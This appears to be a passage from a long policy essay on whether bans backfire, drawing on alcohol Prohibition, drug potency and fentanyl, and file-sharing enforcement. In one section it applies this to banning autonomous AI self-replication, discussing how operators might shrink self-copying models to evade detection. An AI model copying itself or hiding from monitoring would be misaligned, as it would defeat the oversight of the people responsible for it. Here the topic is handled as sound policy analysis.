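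Researchers disagree even about prices. Jacks and colleagues, drawing on Philip Cook's book *Paying the Tab* (2007) and other histories, say that alcohol cost at least five times as much under Prohibition, making the ban work like a very heavy tax. Dills and Miron argue that the usual price comparisons ignore general inflation of about 75%, and that the cheapest illegal drinks sometimes cost less than legal ones had. Miron (1999), in a separate paper also called *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. He suggested that bootleggers saved so much by avoiding taxes and regulation that prices rose little, or that the ban made alcohol more attractive.

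### Poison and murder

Some of the alcohol that people drank under Prohibition was much more dangerous than what it replaced. Industrial alcohol had been exempt from liquor tax since the early 1900s if manufacturers denatured it, which meant adding poisons to make it undrinkable. Bootleggers bought this alcohol and redistilled it to remove the poisons. In the mid-1920s the federal government responded by requiring manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, which is nearly impossible to remove by distilling, but people kept drinking the redistilled alcohol.

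Estimates of deaths from poisonous liquor are poor. Jacks and colleagues cite an estimate of at least 1,600 deaths a year from the government's denaturing rules alone. Charles Norris, the chief medical examiner of New York City, claimed that poisonous liquor of all kinds killed 11,700 people in 1927.

Their own estimate relies on the uneven timing of repeal. Some cities allowed alcohol sales almost immediately, while others stayed dry for years under state or local law. They compared the two groups between 1933 and 1936 and found that legal sales reduced deaths from accidents other than car crashes by 11.6%, or about 3,277 urban deaths a year. They attribute this mainly to fewer poisonings. That is an inference, because the category also includes deaths from causes such as lightning and venomous animals, but it is reasonable, since more drinking would normally be expected to cause more accidents.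 In a longer series for larger cities, the benefit had faded by the fourth year.

The effect of a ban on murder is harder to predict. Gangs that cannot take a dispute to court may settle it with guns, but fewer people get into drunken fights. *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?* (Owens, 2011) compared states that adopted and repealed bans at different times, and found that murder rates did not rise on average when alcohol became illegal. In LSE's *Evidence from prohibition* (2014), Owens attributes this to additional black-market killings roughly cancelling out the reduction in drunken ones. The ages of the victims support this explanation. Owens (2014) found that as temperance laws spread, homicide victims became more concentrated among people in their twenties, which is also the pattern she finds where market violence rises and drunken violence falls.

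In *Murder and the Black Market*, Livingston assembled yearly figures for 64 cities from 1911 to 1929. The published version (Livingston, 2016) reports that state bans reduced homicides as soon as enforcement began but had no measurable effect after three years.

Other studies found more violence. Miron's *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (1999) links stricter enforcement of alcohol and drug bans to higher national homicide rates. Bodenhorn's *Blind Tigers and Redtape Cocktails* examines South Carolina, which replaced private alcohol sales with a state monopoly in 1893. Homicide rose by about 30–60% in the counties that enforced the law more vigorously, even though people could still buy alcohol legally from the state.

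These results conflict less than they seem to. Owens and Livingston mainly measured the effect of having a ban, while Miron and Bodenhorn measured the effect of enforcing one harder. A ban may barely change the murder rate when it is loosely enforced but raise it during a crackdown. The evidence from repeal is too unstable to show whether this is right. In an earlier version of the urban mortality study by Jacks and colleagues, homicides fell by 14.7% after repeal, but the main analysis in the 2023 revision shows no clear effect.

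In the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* (1991), the economist Mark Thornton counts corruption among Prohibition's main harms, along with overloaded courts and prisons. Police and officials certainly took bribes, but nobody has reliably measured how much more corruption there was than before 1920.

### What happened when alcohol came back

Counties legalised alcohol sales at different times, so researchers can also study the ban's effects without relying on national trends. By 1935, 2,120 counties allowed at least some alcohol sales and 991 did not. In *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2017), Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka compared groups of three nearby counties. One had legalised sales, one had stayed dry but bordered a county where alcohol was legal, and one was dry with only dry neighbours.

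Infant mortality rose by 4.0% in the counties that legalised sales, relative to the fully dry ones. It rose by 4.7% in neighbouring dry counties, presumably because people drove across the county line to buy alcohol. The difference between the two increases is not statistically significant, so a local ban beside a legal market seems to have given infants no protection. Applied to the whole country, the estimates imply 26,960 additional infant deaths from 1934 to 1939.

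The likely cause is drinking during pregnancy, whose dangers few people understood at the time. This link remains an assumption because no records show how much pregnant women drank. A later study, *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues, 2023), makes it more plausible. It followed Americans born between 1930 and 1941 and found that those born in states where alcohol was legal had death rates 3.3% higher between 1990 and 2004. Deaths from heart disease and stroke increased, but deaths from car crashes, which exposure in the womb should not affect, did not. Children who were already a few years old when their state legalised alcohol showed no comparable increase.

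### Drinking, health and the policy as a whole

Drinking fell, and the ban probably caused a substantial part of the fall, at least in the early years. The national figures alone cannot establish this, because too much else changed between 1914 and 1922. The repeal studies are more persuasive because they compare neighbouring places in the same years. Infant deaths rose where alcohol became legal, which is hard to explain unless people there started drinking more.

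Prohibition probably improved health too, but the margin is narrow. Jacks and colleagues compare the 3,277 urban deaths that repeal prevented each year with about 4,493 additional infant deaths, a net increase of some 1,200 deaths a year. Including the deaths in later life would raise that figure, but the calculation also omits rural poisonings. If Norris's figure of 11,700 deaths was close to right for a typical year, Prohibition would have caused more deaths than it prevented. Much of the harm from poisoning was avoidable, because the government could have kept the ban without requiring more methanol.

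Whether Prohibition was worthwhile overall depends on its purpose. Levine and Reinarman stress in *From Prohibition to Regulation* that its supporters expected the end of the liquor trade to solve the country's main social and economic problems, and that reducing liver disease was not their aim. By that standard, Prohibition plainly failed. It was also expensive, as federal revenue from taxes on spirits fell from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929. According to the history *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, many Americans considered the ban an intolerable restriction on personal freedom.

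Repeal does not prove that the ban had failed to reduce drinking. Blocker points out that voters elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, in 1928, when speakeasies and bootleggers were already familiar. Voters turned against Prohibition during the Depression, when governments needed tax revenue and workers needed jobs. In the late 1930s, two-fifths of Americans still told pollsters that they favoured a national ban. A milder law that permitted beer and light wine might have lasted longer. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* argues more generally that partial bans can bring large health benefits with an acceptable level of social harm, even without heavy enforcement.

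### A ban against mass demand

Prohibition was meant to change the drinking habits of a large part of the population, possibly a majority. Many of the people who voted for it drank. Alcohol was also easy to make at home, and it could be diverted from several sources that remained legal. If a black market were enough to cancel out a ban, it should have done so here. Most of the evidence suggests that it weakened the ban over time but did not cancel it out.

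Prohibition's effects faded quickly. Miron and Zwiebel estimate that drinking more than doubled within several years. The effect on arrests disappeared after 1922, and the effect of state bans on homicide disappeared after three years of enforcement. The end of the recession explains some of this, but illegal suppliers also had millions of willing customers and needed only a few years to organise.

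That change matters for whether a ban backfires. With drinking at 30% of its old level, total harm would have risen only if the average drink had become more than three times as harmful. At 60–70%, an increase of roughly 45–65% in harm per drink would have been enough. These thresholds assume that the ban caused the entire fall. If it reduced drinking by only 10% in the long run, drinks that were 12% more harmful would have cancelled the benefit, and methanol could plausibly have made them that harmful.

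## The iron law of prohibition and stronger, more compact drugs

A drink could do more harm under Prohibition than before it, partly because of methanol and partly because people drank more spirits and less beer. Critics of drug laws have generalized from that change. Richard Cowan, who later ran the cannabis campaign group NORML, wrote in a 1986 essay on crack cocaine that "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become". He called this the iron law of drug prohibition, according to Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023). If Cowan was right, harder enforcement makes each remaining unit of a banned good more harmful, which is one of the few ways a ban can backfire.

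### Why a cost per unit favours the stronger version

The reasoning behind the rule applies the Alchian–Allen effect from economics. If a grower pays the same freight to ship a good apple as an ordinary one to a distant city, the good apples become cheaper there relative to the ordinary ones, so they make up a larger share of sales.

Suppose that a weak dose of a drug costs $10, a strong dose costs $20, and both take up the same space. A strong dose costs as much as two weak ones. Now suppose that smuggling adds $20 to the cost of each. The prices become $30 and $40, and a strong dose costs only 1.33 times as much as a weak one. In general, if *w* and *s* are the original prices of the weak and strong versions and *c* is the added cost, then

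relative price of the strong version = (*s* + *c*) / (*w* + *c*)

which gets closer to 1 as *c* grows. If the strong dose contains twice as much of the drug, buyers have an even clearer reason to switch. Before the ban, a unit of the drug cost $10 in either form. Afterwards it costs $30 in the weak form and $20 in the strong one.

To get from prices to purchases, economists assume that the two versions are substitutes, that buyers have nothing else to switch to, and that nobody buys differently merely because higher prices have made them poorer. Let *S* and *W* be the quantities that people buy, and *p*ₛ and *p*ᵥᵥ the full prices including *c*. Then

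rate of change of *S*/*W* as *c* rises = (*S*/*W*) × (*e*₁ − *e*₂) × (1/*p*ₛ − 1/*p*ᵥᵥ)

Here *e*₁ is the percentage change in purchases of the strong version when its own price rises by 1%, which is negative, and *e*₂ is the percentage change in purchases of the weak version when the strong version's price rises by 1%, which is positive. Both brackets are therefore negative, so their product is positive and the strong version's share rises. If buyers have a third option, such as another drug, the strong version's share may not rise. Total purchases can fall, because both versions now cost more.

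The argument holds only if the added cost rises with bulk. If smugglers paid bribes equal to the value of each load, both prices would double and the ratio would stay at 2 to 1. Buyers also have to accept the stronger version or not notice the difference, and sellers have to be able to make it and divide it into usable doses.

Even if the argument holds, it applies most directly to goods in transit. A dealer can smuggle pure powder and dilute it near the point of sale, so a drug can become more compact without being stronger when someone takes it.

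### From beer to spirits, and from heroin to fentanyl

Alcohol is the best example. Thornton reports in a Cato Institute paper that Americans spent about as much on beer as on spirits before Prohibition, but spirits and fortified wine then took over almost completely. Another Cato Institute article says that their share of alcohol consumption rose from 40% to almost 90%, and that people quickly went back to beer and ordinary wine after repeal.

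Prices moved as the Alchian–Allen effect suggests. Thornton cites figures from the economist Irving Fisher, a prominent supporter of Prohibition, which show that the price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by 270%. The price of spirits relative to beer therefore fell by more than half. General inflation doesn't affect this comparison because it raises both prices in the same proportion.

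Thornton also reports that most estimates put the strength of Prohibition-era drinks at 150% or more of their strength before or after Prohibition. Undark describes this as an increase of 150%, but 150% of the old strength is an increase of only 50%. Fisher wrote that a tenth as much bootleg liquor was enough to make someone equally drunk, but he was repeating what others had told him, and he blamed poisons as well as concentration.

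Drinkers moved toward spirits when Prohibition began and back toward beer after it ended in 1933, which is good evidence for the iron law. It is much weaker evidence that Prohibition backfired. Thornton says that the harm from stronger drinks more than cancelled the benefit of reduced drinking, but he gives no calculation. He cites Warburton's estimate that purchases of alcohol, measured by alcohol content, may have fallen by 20% between 1911–14 and 1927–30. The ban also seems to have reduced deaths from cirrhosis, even though drinkers had moved to spirits.

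In 2017 the public health researchers Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis extended the argument to opioids. They wrote that pressure on supply had moved Americans from prescription painkillers to heroin, and then to fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid.

The move from painkillers to heroin is mainly an example of displacement, because users could have switched even if heroin were no more compact than the pills it replaced. In 2010 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) warned that reformulating painkillers might lead users to heroin, and by one count heroin deaths rose by 45% the following year.

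The move to fentanyl fits the iron law much better. *The Future of Fentanyl and Other Synthetic Opioids* (Pardo, Taylor and colleagues, 2019), a report from the American research organisation RAND, estimated that the US heroin market had been about 45 tonnes of pure drug a year. If fentanyl is 25 times as potent, 1,800 one-kilogram parcels of it could have replaced a year's supply of heroin. Posting such a parcel from China cost as little as $10.

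Pardo and colleagues also found no evidence that fentanyl had created more opioid users in the United States or Canada, but it killed more of the existing ones. Critics of prohibition need evidence of this kind, in which the number of users stays about the same while the harm to each rises sharply. However, it supports the iron law only if enforcement caused the switch to fentanyl.

### Why fentanyl took over when it did

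Keith Humphreys, a Stanford psychiatry professor whom Undark interviewed, objects that heroin and illicit fentanyl were both prohibited all along, so prohibition alone cannot explain why one replaced the other. Chemists first made fentanyl in 1959, decades before it replaced heroin, and in 1975 the chemist Alexander Shulgin predicted that synthetic drugs would replace heroin. Pardo and colleagues describe four earlier American outbreaks of illegally made fentanyl and its close chemical relatives. All four outbreaks died out.

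| Place | Period | Confirmed deaths | Source | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1979–1988 | 112 | Unknown | Unclear |
| Pittsburgh area | 1988 | 18 | A chemist at a local company | Arrests |
| Boston, New York and nearby areas | 1992–1993 | 126 | One laboratory in Kansas | Arrest of the chemist |
| Chicago, Detroit and Philadelphia | 2005–2007 | 1,013 | One laboratory in Mexico | Police closed the laboratory |

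In at least three of these cases, enforcement kept a stronger, more compact drug off the market, the opposite of what Cowan's rule implies. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Undark that efforts to control illicit fentanyl before 2014 had probably saved lives.

Dealers also had practical reasons to stay with heroin. According to the NYU Marron Institute's *A Primer on Fentanyl(s)*, a street dealer would have needed remarkable skill to dilute fentanyl evenly enough to avoid killing customers. Heroin was getting cheaper too, so dealers had less reason to replace it.

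Pardo and colleagues attribute the change around 2013 to several developments that coincided. Simpler production methods had spread online, China's chemical industry had grown too large for its regulators to oversee, and cryptocurrency and cheap international post let small dealers buy directly from manufacturers. One discount postal service carried about 27 million packages from China to the United States in 2012 and nearly 500 million in 2017. Fentanyl had always been compact, so that alone cannot explain the timing.

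The differences between states in 2017 are weaker evidence against the iron law than they seemed at the time. Ten states with little more than a tenth of the US population accounted for a third of synthetic opioid overdoses that year, although federal drug law was the same everywhere. But some of that difference arose because fentanyl reached some states later than others. *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026) describes how fentanyl spread slowly from east to west, with deaths in Washington State rising sharply between 2019 and 2021.

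Estonia gives the law some support. Fentanyl replaced heroin there after the Taliban banned opium poppies in 2001 and heroin became scarce in Europe. Pardo and colleagues know of no market where fentanyl became dominant and was then replaced by a weaker opioid, so a temporary shortage might have permanent effects. But most of Europe had the same shortage without switching to fentanyl, and illicit fentanyl remained absent even from nearby Finland.

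The Alchian–Allen effect also assumes that buyers compare prices and choose. Many long-time heroin users preferred to avoid fentanyl, but dealers mixed it into heroin or sold it as fake prescription pills. Suppliers switched to fentanyl to reduce their own costs, often without telling anyone.

Some traffickers also cared little about bulk. Caulkins points out that many pills arriving from Mexico weigh 120 milligrams and contain about two milligrams of fentanyl. If the extra weight mattered to the traffickers, they could press the pills on the American side of the border. Pardo and colleagues report that seized drugs were more than 90% pure in parcels from China but typically 5–10% pure at the Mexican border. Bulk seems to matter much more to someone using the post than to an organisation that can fill a vehicle.

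### Stronger products without a ban

People often cite stronger cannabis as an example of the iron law, including people who compare limits on AI with drug prohibition. Thornton's early research linked the potency of cannabis to the size of enforcement budgets. But the concentration of THC, the drug's main psychoactive compound, kept rising after many American states legalised it. Humphreys also cites wine, which has become more alcoholic, and cigarettes, which manufacturers enrich with nicotine. He concludes that companies make stronger products because such products are profitable, and that prohibition has nothing to do with it.

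His examples show that potency can rise without a ban, so a rise under a ban does little to show that the ban caused it. They don't support his broader conclusion, because enforcement could still make potency rise faster. To test this, researchers would have to compare how fast THC levels rise under strict enforcement, under lax enforcement and in legal shops, and separate the effect of the law from that of better growing methods.

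Defenders of the iron law now mostly argue for a weaker version. Beletsky says it is a useful rule of thumb and "not an ironclad law", and Davis calls it a common-sense observation. Peter Reuter, a drug policy researcher at the University of Maryland, dislikes the name but accepts that it describes something fairly general. Counterexamples don't refute a rule of thumb, but legislators cannot use one to predict whether a particular ban will make the banned product stronger.

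### Crackdowns that made drugs weaker

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of ephedrine, a chemical methamphetamine producers needed. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half and treatment admissions by 35%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

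The effect did not last. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their old levels within eighteen months. In *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, Pollack explains that suppliers had too many ways to find new manufacturing processes. Dobkin and Nicosia, whose conclusion Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, suggested that the operation had worked because few suppliers controlled the ingredients. They doubted that governments could repeat it with cocaine or heroin.

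While the shortage lasted, tougher enforcement made the drug weaker and users healthier. This contradicts Cowan's wording but not the arithmetic behind it, because the government had raised the cost of the active drug itself. If the strong dose in the earlier example contains two units of the drug and the weak dose contains one, a shortage that adds $20 to the cost of each unit raises the weak dose to $30 and the strong one to $60. The ratio is still 2 to 1, so buyers have no new reason to prefer the strong dose.

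Dealers also have a reason to dilute drugs. *Organised crime and the efforts to combat it* describes dilution as a way to ration a scarce drug among customers, and argues that purity stays low afterwards because buyers get used to the weaker product and rarely complain. Methamphetamine did not follow this pattern.

Other controls on ingredients have had similar results. Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* reviewed twelve studies covering heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine, which associated such controls with lower purity and fewer people needing treatment or hospital care. James Cunningham's team produced all twelve, so independent confirmation would be useful. Another study, *Mexico's precursor chemical controls* by Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, examined the less potent types of methamphetamine that emerged in the United States when Mexico restricted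 the usual ingredients.

Producers eventually solved that problem too. The DEA's *CY 2023 Methamphetamine Annual Report* (2025) found that samples from 706 American seizures averaged 95.5% purity and that producers were isolating the more potent form of the drug. UNODC, the United Nations drugs office, reports that purity stayed at around 95% from 2021 to 2024. These figures are weak evidence for the iron law, because purity was already 90% before the 1995 operation and has little room to rise.

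A more recent and much larger case may be under way with fentanyl. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues write that annual deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and that the rate of fentanyl deaths had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. They think a sudden shortage of fentanyl may explain much of the fall. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that tighter Chinese controls on ingredients probably caused the shortage, which also reduced the drug's potency.

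Humphreys, Caulkins and Reuter, three of the paper's six authors, had already expressed reservations about the iron law. But Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, who had defended the law before a congressional committee in 2023, also calls the paper excellent in *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* (2026).

Midgette and Reuter find that fentanyl deaths fell by about half between June 2023 and August 2025. Deaths from stimulants without fentanyl barely changed, which suggests that the cause was specific to fentanyl. They examine two popular explanations and conclude that neither access to the overdose antidote naloxone nor access to the treatment drug buprenorphine had expanded enough to account for the fall.

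China's role is less certain. Critics doubt that its government had taken effective action by June 2023, when deaths began to fall. The DEA reported that fentanyl purity fell throughout 2024 and that Mexican producers had trouble getting ingredients, but deaths were already falling by then. Users may also have become more cautious as dealers mixed in xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that can cause severe skin wounds, and counterfeit pills may have become more consistent. Midgette and Reuter call the decline in deaths largely a puzzle.

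If a shortage was responsible, it has already lasted longer than the methamphetamine shortage, and no stronger opioid has replaced fentanyl widely enough to keep deaths at their old level. Cowan's rule would then need substantial correction, because how enforcement hinders suppliers would matter more than how intense it is. Searching vehicles and parcels makes bulky drugs riskier to move and so favours compact ones, while a shortage of ingredients makes the drug scarce and encourages dilution.

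Enforcement can also cause deaths without making drugs stronger on average. A study of Marion County, Indiana, described in Undark, found that fatal overdoses rose near where police had seized opioids and stayed higher for three weeks. Users had probably lost their regular dealer and bought something unfamiliar. Jennifer Carroll, who co-wrote the study, says that people die because they cannot judge the dose, and that potency in itself is not the main problem. A ban could therefore backfire by making the supply less predictable, even if the iron law were false.

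### Capability per gigabyte

For AI models, the nearest equivalent to potency is capability per gigabyte of memory. A smaller model is quicker to transfer, fits on more machines and may be harder for a machine's owner to notice. If investigators looked for unusual memory use or large transfers, larger models would be more likely to be caught, much as bulkier drugs are in a border search.

The comparison with spirits is loose, though, because whisky contains the same alcohol as beer in less liquid, whereas a small AI model is usually less capable than a large one of the same generation. An operator who chose a smaller model to avoid detection would normally give up some capability, so enforcement could make copies both more compact and less dangerous.

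If every copy ran the same risk of discovery whatever its size, that risk would work like the $20 on each dose, and operators would instead have reason to make fewer copies of a more capable model. Each copy might be more dangerous, but it would be larger rather than more compact.

Drugs and AI models also differ in price. People buy weak drugs partly because strong ones cost more, and the Alchian–Allen effect works by narrowing that relative price gap. Open-weight models are free to download, so if two of them need the same memory and run at the same speed, an operator will choose the more capable one with or without a ban. Enforcement can hardly change that choice. It could still encourage people to develop better small models, but someone would need the money and skill to train them.

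Small models have been improving quickly without any ban, as Palisade's self-copying experiment showed. Companies have commercial reasons to make them, since they cost less to run and work on cheaper hardware. If a government banned autonomous replication next year and self-copying models then became smaller, that would be no more evidence for the iron law than stronger cannabis is.

A break in the trend would be better evidence. Suppose the memory a model needs to pass a fixed self-copying test had been halving every year and stood at 16 gigabytes when a ban began. If it then fell to 8 gigabytes after one year and 4 after two, the ban would have had no visible effect. If it instead fell to 4 and then 1, something would have sped up the trend.

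To link the acceleration to the ban, researchers would need to compare self-copying with abilities that remained legal, such as translation. If the memory needed for translation kept halving at the old rate, general progress in AI would be a less likely explanation. Researchers could also compare the copies that investigators find in strictly and loosely policed countries, allowing for small copies being harder to find. The most convincing evidence would be operators returning to larger models once enforcement eased, as drinkers returned to beer after Prohibition ended in 1933.

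## How file-sharing networks changed under legal attack

Copying a song or a file of AI weights costs almost nothing, whereas smugglers have to pay for every bottle or kilogram they move. In that respect, the closest precedent for a replication ban is online file-sharing, in which people pass each other copies of music and films without the owners' permission. Record companies and film studios have fought it in court since 1999. Over that time, network designs moved roughly toward having fewer parts that a court could close. Contrary to the usual account, though, users did not always move to one of these harder-to-close networks when a court closed theirs.

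### From Napster to distributed lookup

Napster, which appeared in June 1999, left the music on its users' computers. The company ran central servers with an index of who was online and which songs they offered. A user searched the index and fetched the song directly from another user. Nobody could find songs without the index, so a court could stop the sharing on Napster by acting against one company. American record companies sued in December 1999, an appeals court largely sided with them in February 2001, and Napster switched off its service that July.

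Gnutella had no central index. Programmers at Nullsoft, a subsidiary of AOL, released it in March 2000. AOL withdrew it almost immediately, but outsiders worked out how it operated and wrote compatible programs. Each program sent a search to a few other users' computers, which passed it on to their own neighbours, up to a fixed number of steps. The network could survive the loss of any one machine, but searches created a lot of traffic and often missed files on computers further away in the network. Courts could still act against individual users and companies that distributed the software, as an American court did in 2010 against the company behind LimeWire, a popular Gnutella program.

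KaZaA, released in 2001, was a compromise between the two. It turned users' faster computers into "supernodes", which indexed the files on the machines around them and passed searches to one another. This made searching quicker, and the company did not own the computers that held the index. Studios and record companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, which distributed similar software. The lower courts sided with the two firms, partly because users could have kept sharing files even if both had closed. The US Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2005, ruling that a firm is liable if it distributes software with the aim of promoting copyright infringement. Grokster closed the same year, so decentralisation had protected the network without protecting the businesses that made money from it.

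The programmer Bram Cohen released BitTorrent in 2001 as an efficient way to distribute large files. It splits a file into pieces, and each user downloads pieces from many others while uploading those they already have. At first it depended on servers called trackers, which told users who else had the file, and on websites where people found the small "torrent" files that start a download. Courts and police could target both. Swedish police seized the servers of The Pirate Bay, the best-known torrent site, in 2006, but the site was back online within days.

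In 2005 BitTorrent programs began to add distributed lookup, which divides the tracker's job among the users. Every file and every computer has a long identifying number, and the computers whose numbers are closest to a file's number keep the list of who has that file. A program looking for the file asks the computers it knows of for others with closer numbers. Each step roughly halves the remaining distance to the file's number, so a search among a million computers takes about 20 steps. A court can still close the websites that list files, or the few well-known servers that help newcomers join, but existing users can keep sharing files without either.

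The lawsuits probably had more effect on which of the available designs people used than on whether new ones were created. Gnutella and KaZaA both appeared before Napster closed, and Bram Cohen designed BitTorrent to solve a technical problem.

Many users later went back to central servers. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) describes a partial shift in film piracy from BitTorrent to cyberlockers, which store files on their own servers and let users share links to them. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) cites a 2011 survey of Germans who watched unlicensed films and series. About 80% mainly used cyberlockers and streaming sites, and only 2% mainly used BitTorrent. Although these services were the easiest to close, most of these viewers still preferred them after a decade of lawsuits because they were the easiest to use.

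### Closing one big site

Megaupload was among the largest cyberlockers, with 25 petabytes of files and a reported 4% of the world's internet traffic. The US Department of Justice closed it in January 2012 and seized its servers. Danaher and Smith measured the effect on legal sales by comparing countries where its popularity differed. In December 2011, about 17% of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with less than 2% in the United States. If the closure led people to pay for films, sales should have risen most in countries where Megaupload had been popular, such as Spain.

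Across 12 countries, three film studios earned an estimated 6.5–8.5% more from digital sales and rentals in the 18 weeks after the closure than they would have without it. The researchers repeated the comparison a year later, when there was no closure, and found no such pattern.

Still, few of Megaupload's users seem to have started paying. The two sites had about 24 million visitors in those countries in December 2011, but the estimated gain was only 53,500–66,400 purchases and rentals a week. Other studios presumably gained too. Some of the estimated gain may also have come from users of other cyberlockers, some of which restricted sharing after the arrests.

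German authorities had closed kino.to seven months earlier, with less success. The site hosted almost no films itself but linked to copies on cyberlockers, and it received about 79% of German visits to unlicensed streaming sites. Aguiar and colleagues tracked the browsing of 5,000 people in Germany throughout 2011, and of 5,000 each in France, Italy and the United Kingdom for comparison. Germans who had used kino.to reduced their visits to piracy sites by only 27% and did not turn to legal services.

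Rivals took over most of the traffic. The second-largest site grew, and a new site, kinoX.to, opened after four weeks and immediately took a fifth of the market. Four weeks later, the market was split about equally among the second-largest site, kinoX.to and a group of 17 smaller sites. A second police operation would have had to close several sites to reach as many users.

People who had never visited kino.to but read about its closure also increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. The effect came mainly from articles that named alternatives or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. This estimate is based on just 100 readers, who may already have been unusually curious about piracy. If it is right, enforcement caused some additional piracy, which is one way a ban can backfire. But the effect was far too small to make this closure backfire overall, since total German visits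 to piracy sites still fell by 4.5%.

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) suggests why the two closures had such different results. Closing Megaupload removed the films themselves, so somebody had to upload them again elsewhere, whereas closing kino.to removed only a list of links that a competitor could easily replace. The paper acknowledges that the countries and dates also differed. Germany had few good legal services to switch to in 2011, and Netflix did not arrive there until 2014.

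### Threatening the users

Other governments targeted people who downloaded files. In April 2009 Sweden gave copyright owners the right to request the personal details of suspected file-sharers. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, and found that the law reduced internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% in the first six months. After that the effects almost disappeared.

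According to TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014), internet traffic fell the day Sweden's anti-piracy law took effect, but only the rise in digital music sales lasted. Courts dealt with a handful of file-sharers in the first few years, while hundreds of thousands of people took steps to get around the law. Swedes seem to have reacted to a risk of punishment that turned out to be small. Prohibition also lost much of its effect within a few years, as illegal suppliers took time to organise, but file-sharers only had to notice that the authorities were catching hardly anyone.

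France passed a "three strikes" law in 2009, known as HADOPI after the agency that enforced it. After two warnings, a judge could suspend a file-sharer's internet account for up to a month. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared iTunes sales in France with those in five other European countries. French sales rose relative to the others in spring 2009, while parliament was debating the law, and averaged 22–25% more than the researchers would have expected without the law. The agency did not send its first warnings until September 2010 and had punished nobody by the time the study ended in May 2011.

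An effect that begins before the law is in force could come from publicity or from something unrelated. Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report On How French Three Strikes Law* (2012) argued that iPhone data undercut the result, presumably because more iPhones would mean more iTunes customers. Danaher and colleagues found evidence pointing to the law. Sales rose by 30% in rap and hip hop, which people pirated heavily, but by only 7% in a group of less pirated genres that included classical and jazz. An iPhone boom should have helped both groups, although perhaps not equally. But with only six countries to compare, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the genre evidence is weak.

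Danaher, Hersh and colleagues summarise a later study of similar laws in six countries, which found no increase in cinema revenue. They also describe research which found that the American record industry's lawsuits against individual file-sharers made people share less, but that most of the music remained available.

Industry funding is a reason for some caution about these findings. The international record industry federation paid Danaher to present the French results and to write a non-technical version. The research centre behind the studies of Megaupload and website blocking receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, though the researchers say they worked independently. Adermon and Liang, economists at Uppsala University, also found a large initial effect, so the evidence that enforcement can change behaviour does not depend on the industry-funded work.

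### Blocking many sites at once

In three waves, British courts ordered the largest internet providers to block piracy sites. The sites and their files stayed online, but the providers' customers could no longer reach them without a workaround such as a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from another country.

Danaher, Hersh and colleagues measured the blocks' effects by comparing people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. If the blocks worked, the heavy users' behaviour should have changed more.

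| Date | Sites blocked | Visits to paid streaming sites by affected users | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to VPN sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | No lasting change | Rose for torrent sites | Rose |
| November 2013 | 19 | Rose by 8% | Fell for cyberlockers, but not for torrent sites | Rose |
| November 2014 | 53 | Rose by 7–12% | Fell | No clear change |

Blocking one site therefore achieved little, as Dutch researchers had also found when providers in the Netherlands blocked The Pirate Bay. Blocking many sites did more, probably because it made piracy less convenient. Several of the sites blocked in 2013 listed links to cyberlockers, so blocking them made films on cyberlockers harder to find. Visits to cyberlockers fell but visits to torrent sites did not, whereas both should have fallen if the blocks had mainly frightened people.

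People in Britain also used paid streaming much more in 2014 than in 2012. Netflix had arrived only four months before the first block, so some of the improvement may have come from better legal services rather than from blocking more sites. The researchers also had only three months of data after each wave of blocking, and Sweden's results looked good for only six months.

### Competing with free

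Legal streaming reduced piracy without any new threat to users. In *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015) studied the growth of Spotify, which offered a large catalogue for $10 a month, or free with advertisements. They combined play counts for Spotify's most popular songs with records of torrent downloads for 8,000 artists. Every 47 additional plays on Spotify went with about one fewer unpaid download. That rate of substitution is plausible because a person who downloads a song may play it dozens of times.

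The estimate assumes that Spotify's growth was unrelated to other changes in people's demand for music. When Aguiar and Waldfogel compared individual artists, those with more streams also had more unpaid downloads, perhaps because popular artists attract more of both. The published version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (2018), again concludes that streaming displaces piracy. It also finds that record companies roughly broke even, because streaming also replaced some paid downloads.

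Two other findings cited by Aguiar and colleagues suggest that legal supply affects piracy. When a supplier removed programmes from iTunes in the United States, piracy of those programmes increased. In the Netherlands, music piracy fell from 35% to 23% between 2008 and 2012, while video piracy rose from 11% to 18%. The researchers who surveyed Dutch consumers attributed the difference to better prices and availability for music.

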